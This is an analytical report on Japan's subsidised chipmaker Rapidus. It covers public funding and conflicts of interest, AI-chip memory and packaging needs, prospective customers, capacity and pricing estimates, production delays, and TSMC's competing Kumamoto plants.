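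Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, has attacked the cost. In a handout for a budget committee hearing, *半導体基金に国費投入 7年間で 5.8兆円* (Tatsumi, 2025), he calculated that the state had put ¥5.8 trillion into chip-related funds in seven years. By then it had approved up to ¥920 billion for Rapidus, a figure that nearly tripled over the next sixteen months.

Tetsuro Higashi, who chairs Rapidus, also chaired METI's chip strategy panel, according to the handout. The panel's members included executives of Denso, NTT and NEC, three of Rapidus's founding shareholders. Koike sits on a government working group, set up in 2026, that is helping to plan public and private investment in AI and chips. People with a stake in Rapidus have therefore helped to shape the policy that funds it. A separate advisory council reviewed the company's application, which partly addresses this concern.

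The money is also heavily concentrated in Rapidus, so much of Japan's chip policy now depends on one company's process working. Research contracts with Rapidus and a purchase of its shares come to about ¥780 billion for fiscal 2026, over 60% of the ¥1.24 trillion that METI's draft budget set aside that year for its AI and chip programme. The government can fairly reply that a leading-edge plant is too expensive to build on a small scale, and that splitting the money between two companies might leave both short.

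Perhaps the most serious worry is that the state will find it hard to stop paying. Akazawa has called Rapidus a national project that "must succeed", which makes a threat to withdraw support less believable. Outside experts review the research each year before METI releases more money, and parliament votes on the budget. IPA's *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025) requires the agency to reconsider each time whether further support is necessary. But none of these safeguards sets a date or a technical result at which support must end.

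Loan guarantees would make it even harder for the state to stop supporting Rapidus. A guarantee costs the state little at first and is not counted in the ¥2.9 trillion total. But if Rapidus ran out of money, the state would have to repay the guaranteed loans as well as lose its shares, so another rescue could look cheaper. The Japanese government did let the chipmaker Elpida fail in 2012 after supporting it, but it had far less money at stake.

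## Customers and the place of Rapidus in AI-chip supply

In July 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies, but none had signed a volume order, according to Tom's Hardware. It most wants to supply designers of processors for AI data centres. Those processors need a logic chip, which Rapidus plans to make, along with fast memory and advanced packaging.

### What an AI processor needs besides logic

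A large AI model does not fit in a chip's SRAM. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, hundreds of times what a large processor's SRAM can hold. In the simplest way of running the model, the processor reads all 70 gigabytes for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so producing 20 tokens a second requires reading 1.4 terabytes a second.

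High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can supply data at that rate. Its makers stack DRAM chips and connect them with vertical wires. The stack sits right beside the processor, with more than a thousand data lines between the two. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry so many fine wires, so the manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. This is one form of advanced packaging. Packaging also lets designers split a large processor into several smaller chips, or chiplets, so that a defect ruins less silicon.

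Rapidus plans to offer logic chips and packaging, but it does not make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging as central to the company's plans, along with design support and testing. Offering packaging makes sense for supply security, because if wafers from Chitose had to go to Taiwan for packaging, a blockade of Taiwan would still delay the finished processors.

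### The packaging line at Seiko Epson's plant

In October 2024 Rapidus began setting up a packaging research centre, Rapidus Chiplet Solutions, at Seiko Epson's Chitose plant, next to IIM-1. The clean room covers about 9,000 square metres, according to Rapidus. Design & Reuse reports that equipment began arriving in April 2025 and that the centre ran at limited capacity for a year before starting full-scale operation in April 2026. It has pilot lines for several packaging methods, including silicon interposers and hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder.

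The most unusual product so far is a prototype interposer panel 600 mm square. Manufacturers often make interposers on round 300 mm wafers. Rapidus expects the larger panels to give higher output at lower cost, according to 3D InCites' *Rapidus to produce 600mm x 600mm large format RDL panels* (2026). A panel has about five times the area of a wafer, and rectangular interposers waste less space on a square panel than on a round wafer. A panel has room for 49 interposers 80 mm square, compared with seven on a wafer.

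Large panels, however, bend more easily than wafers, and fine wiring is harder to print evenly across them. Yield matters a great deal at this stage because a faulty interposer can waste a working processor and several stacks of expensive memory. Rapidus planned to test its manufacturing processes for packages with side-by-side chips and stacked chips in fiscal 2026, so its packaging is also still in development.

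### Is there room for another supplier?

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its leading plants are concentrated in Taiwan. A war, blockade or large earthquake there could cut off much of the supply. Even in normal times, customers have to compete for manufacturing capacity. In an April 2026 review of Rapidus's rivals, METI cites reports that TSMC's 2nm capacity for the year was fully booked.

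Smaller customers may find it hardest to get manufacturing capacity. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that TSMC would keep most of the market, but that many customers in the remaining 20% cannot get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small or low priority. 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Reuters article, also quotes Koike as saying that one or two leading manufacturers are far from enough.

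In 2025, Rapidus estimated, partly from industry data on chip plants, that the world's supply of 2nm chips would fall about 10–30% short of demand in fiscal 2030. METI notes that other analyses found a similar gap. However, Rapidus needs the gap to exist, and its forecast depends heavily on how much its rivals build.

If demand in 2030 were, for example, 250,000 wafers a month, the shortfall would be 25,000 to 75,000. In late November 2025, days after METI selected Rapidus, news reports said that TSMC planned three more 2nm plants in southern Taiwan, which might add 45,000–60,000 wafers a month. Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, was originally expected to make about 20,000 2nm wafers a month, but later reports suggested that it might make 50,000 if it won enough customers. Together, the TSMC plants and the increase at Taylor would add 75,000–90,000 wafers a month, enough to cover the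 largest shortfall in this example. Rapidus probably made its estimate before these reports appeared.

None of this extra capacity is certain, and demand may exceed the forecast. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would invest $175–185 billion that year, citing demand for AI computing. A shortage in 2030 is therefore plausible, but its size is very hard to predict.

Location is a stronger argument for Rapidus than a chip shortage. Three more plants in Taiwan would relieve a shortage but leave the world just as dependent on the island. Samsung's Texas plant would reduce that dependence, and so might TSMC's site in Arizona, where the company bought about 900 more acres in January 2026. A plant in Hokkaido would add another location but would not be the only alternative to Taiwan.

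### How much Chitose could make

Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 roughly a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. A wafer has room for about 65 large AI chips of 800 mm² each. If the plant made nothing else, its monthly output before yield losses would be

$$25{,}000 \times 65 \approx 1.6 \text{ million chips}.$$

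This is an illustration, since the plant will make a mix of chips and some will fail. About 800,000 would work at a yield of 50%, and about 325,000 at 20%. Some AI processors combine two such chips, which would halve the number of finished processors. The initial 6,000 wafers a month would produce 390,000 chips before yield losses.

Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 a wafer, less than TSMC, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). At that price, its plant would bring in about $6 billion a year, or roughly ¥950 billion, at full capacity. The 2nm generation costs more than ¥4 trillion to develop and equip, so Rapidus would need over four years of such sales to cover it, before paying for staff, materials and electricity. At half capacity, the plant would earn half as much, but its machines would cost the same.

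### Who has committed to Rapidus

The table below lists the known relationships, from the loosest to the firmest. The information on Fujitsu, IBM Japan and Canon comes from TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026), which relays Japanese press reports.

| Relationship | Companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | More than 60, mostly foreign | No commitment |
| Rough price estimates | About 10 of those | No commitment |
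| Design partnerships | Tenstorrent (2023), Esperanto (2024) | Agreements to cooperate |
| State-supported 2nm designs | Fujitsu, IBM Japan | Expected to use Rapidus |
| 1.4nm AI chip | Fujitsu | Reported plan to use Rapidus |
| Image-processing chip for cameras | Canon | Reported order, size not given |
| Signed volume order | None known in July 2026 | |

The number of companies in talks is a poor guide to future sales. Koike was already naming Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as discussion partners in April 2025, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*, but none of them is among the firmer relationships. Talks take little effort for a large company and might help it negotiate a better price with TSMC. The ten or so price estimates are somewhat better evidence, because a company has to describe roughly what it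 wants before Rapidus can estimate a price.

Tenstorrent, a Canadian chip designer, agreed to work with Rapidus's partners on a chip for running AI in devices outside data centres. In July 2026 Qualcomm was considering buying Tenstorrent. A takeover could bring Rapidus closer to a major customer, or it could draw Tenstorrent towards Samsung, a rival manufacturer. Qualcomm's chief executive had said in January that the company was discussing 2nm manufacturing with Samsung. Esperanto, which designed chips for running trained AI models, signed only a memorandum of cooperation.

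Fujitsu is probably Rapidus's most important prospective customer in Japan. The state agency NEDO is providing up to ¥58.5 billion for Fujitsu's AI chip development and up to ¥17.5 billion for IBM Japan's. These designs would give Rapidus useful work, but they are weak evidence of market demand because the state is paying for both the foundry and part of its customers' development costs. IBM also supplied Rapidus's process technology, so it has its own reasons to want the company to succeed.

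TrendForce describes Fujitsu's 1.4nm chip as a processor specialised for AI, while Tom's Hardware reports that Fujitsu was considering Rapidus for the main processor of a successor to its Fugaku supercomputer, around 2029. These may be separate projects. In either case, Rapidus cannot make the chip until it has developed its next-generation process. Fujitsu already gets its first 2nm processor, MONAKA, from the American company Broadcom, which began shipping it in February 2026.

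TrendForce, citing Nikkei, counts the Canon order as a major deal, but Tom's Hardware reported three months later that no customer had signed a volume agreement. Both reports could be right if Canon has ordered only design work and trial chips.

Since July, Rapidus has mainly added partners that help other companies design chips. On 5 October it announced a network of 17 partners, including the American design-software company Synopsys and the Indian IT company Infosys (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026, *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*). The network, called Rapidus CORE, also includes Malaysian chip designers and Singapore's Quest Global (Tan, 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*). Rapidus has also announced a partnership with HCLTech, another Indian IT company.

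Such partners matter because a small customer may not have enough engineers to design a 2nm chip alone, but the partners do not buy wafers themselves. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, told Reuters that the October announcement showed early progress but not commercial viability. Koike had predicted in February that customers would start making announcements in the second half of 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a volume order, and Rapidus's spokesperson was still calling the fabless companies "potential customers", according to 凤凰网.

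### What the delay changes

Rapidus had planned to serve AI data-centre customers first, but it has postponed their high-performance chips and now puts chips for cars and robots ahead of them. Large orders will probably be for the high-performance chips, so Rapidus is likely to make only limited volumes in fiscal 2027, Faisal reports, citing Nikkei.

Cars and robots may be a difficult first market. According to Tom's Hardware, Rapidus has said its 2nm chips could cost about ten times as much as the chips now common in Japan. A carmaker might pay that for a computer that drives the car, but not for the many simple chips that control windows or brakes. Carmakers also test new chips for a long time before putting them into vehicles. But starting with simpler chips gives Rapidus time to improve its yield before it attempts large ones.

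The delay also widens the gap between Rapidus and established foundries. TSMC began 2nm production in late 2025 and has been making chips steadily for Apple since the summer of 2026, according to 环球网. Samsung also started in 2025. If Rapidus begins making high-performance chips in April 2028, the earliest date it now gives, it will be more than two years behind both.

By then TSMC may be close to its next generation. TrendForce (2025) cites reports that TSMC aims to mass-produce 1.4nm chips in the second half of 2028. Rapidus plans to start building a second plant in fiscal 2027 and make 1.4nm chips there in 2029. This schedule would put it only about a year behind TSMC, but it assumes that Rapidus can develop 1.4nm while finishing a late 2nm design kit and raising output at its first plant. If 1.4nm is also delayed, Rapidus may be selling its best 2nm chips just as the most demanding customers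 switch to newer ones. Less demanding customers could still buy them, since foundries sell older generations for many years.

### Speed against a proven record

Rapidus hopes to attract customers by making small batches quickly. Processing wafers one at a time should shorten the wait for a first chip. Koike said in February that the market was moving towards this model and that he would keep putting speed ahead of volume. A startup designing a specialised AI chip might accept some risk to get it months earlier, especially if TSMC has no capacity for a small order.

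Rapidus would find it difficult to fill the plant with small customers alone. If the average customer ordered 500 wafers a month (an invented figure), Rapidus would need 50 customers to use all 25,000 wafers, nearly as many as it is talking to. If the company stayed smaller, it would have to spread the cost of its machines over fewer wafers. It probably needs at least a few large customers as well as the small ones.

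Large customers have more to lose by trying Rapidus. An executive at one potential customer, speaking anonymously to Reuters, said that his company already uses TSMC and could not move everything to Rapidus. He feared that TSMC would not take the company back if the attempt failed. This fear may be exaggerated, but the possibility alone can be enough to deter a customer. A company that tried Rapidus would also have to pay for a second design.

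A low wafer price may not make up for these risks. Suppose a wafer holds 65 large chips. Rapidus charges $20,000 per wafer and 20% of the chips work, while an established foundry charges $30,000 and 50% work. These yields and the rival's price are illustrative. Each working chip would cost about $1,540 from Rapidus and $920 from the rival. Rapidus could agree to charge only for working chips, but it would then bear the losses.

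Customers sometimes choose a foundry other than TSMC. Tesla signed a contract with Samsung worth about $16.5 billion, running to 2033, and plans to have its AI6 chip made at Samsung's Texas plant. This supports the idea that large buyers want a second source, but in April METI still knew of no other confirmed customer for the plant. If Samsung, which has made chips for decades, struggles to fill a 2nm plant, Rapidus will probably find it harder.

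Rapidus's most realistic way to win customers may be to take smaller orders from companies that keep using TSMC. A customer could have Rapidus make one chiplet or a less important product and keep its main processor at TSMC. This would let it judge the quality of Rapidus's work without risking its whole business, though Rapidus would need many such orders to fill the plant.

### Japan's other route: TSMC in Kumamoto

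Japan is also paying TSMC to make chips on the southern island of Kyushu. The first plant in Kumamoto, which Sony, Denso and Toyota also back, began mass production in December 2024. It makes older generations of chips, from 28nm to 12nm, mainly for cars and industry. Construction of a second plant began in 2025. TSMC has since upgraded the plant's planned technology to 4nm and then 3nm, with production expected around 2028.

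The Kumamoto plants carry far less technical risk than Rapidus because TSMC has already made these generations of chips elsewhere. They may also compete with Rapidus for its first customers. Sony, Denso and Toyota have invested in both ventures, and by 2028 they may be able to buy 3nm chips made in Japan by TSMC, which may be good enough for many cars and robots.

Rapidus's 2nm chips would be a generation ahead of Kumamoto's, and Japan would control the process, whereas TSMC decides in Taiwan which technology to bring to Japan. But if the main aim is to secure chips for Japanese industry during a crisis in Taiwan, the second Kumamoto plant could meet part of that need at about the same time and with much less risk. The case for Rapidus therefore depends largely on whether Japan needs 2nm chips specifically and whether it needs its own manufacturer.
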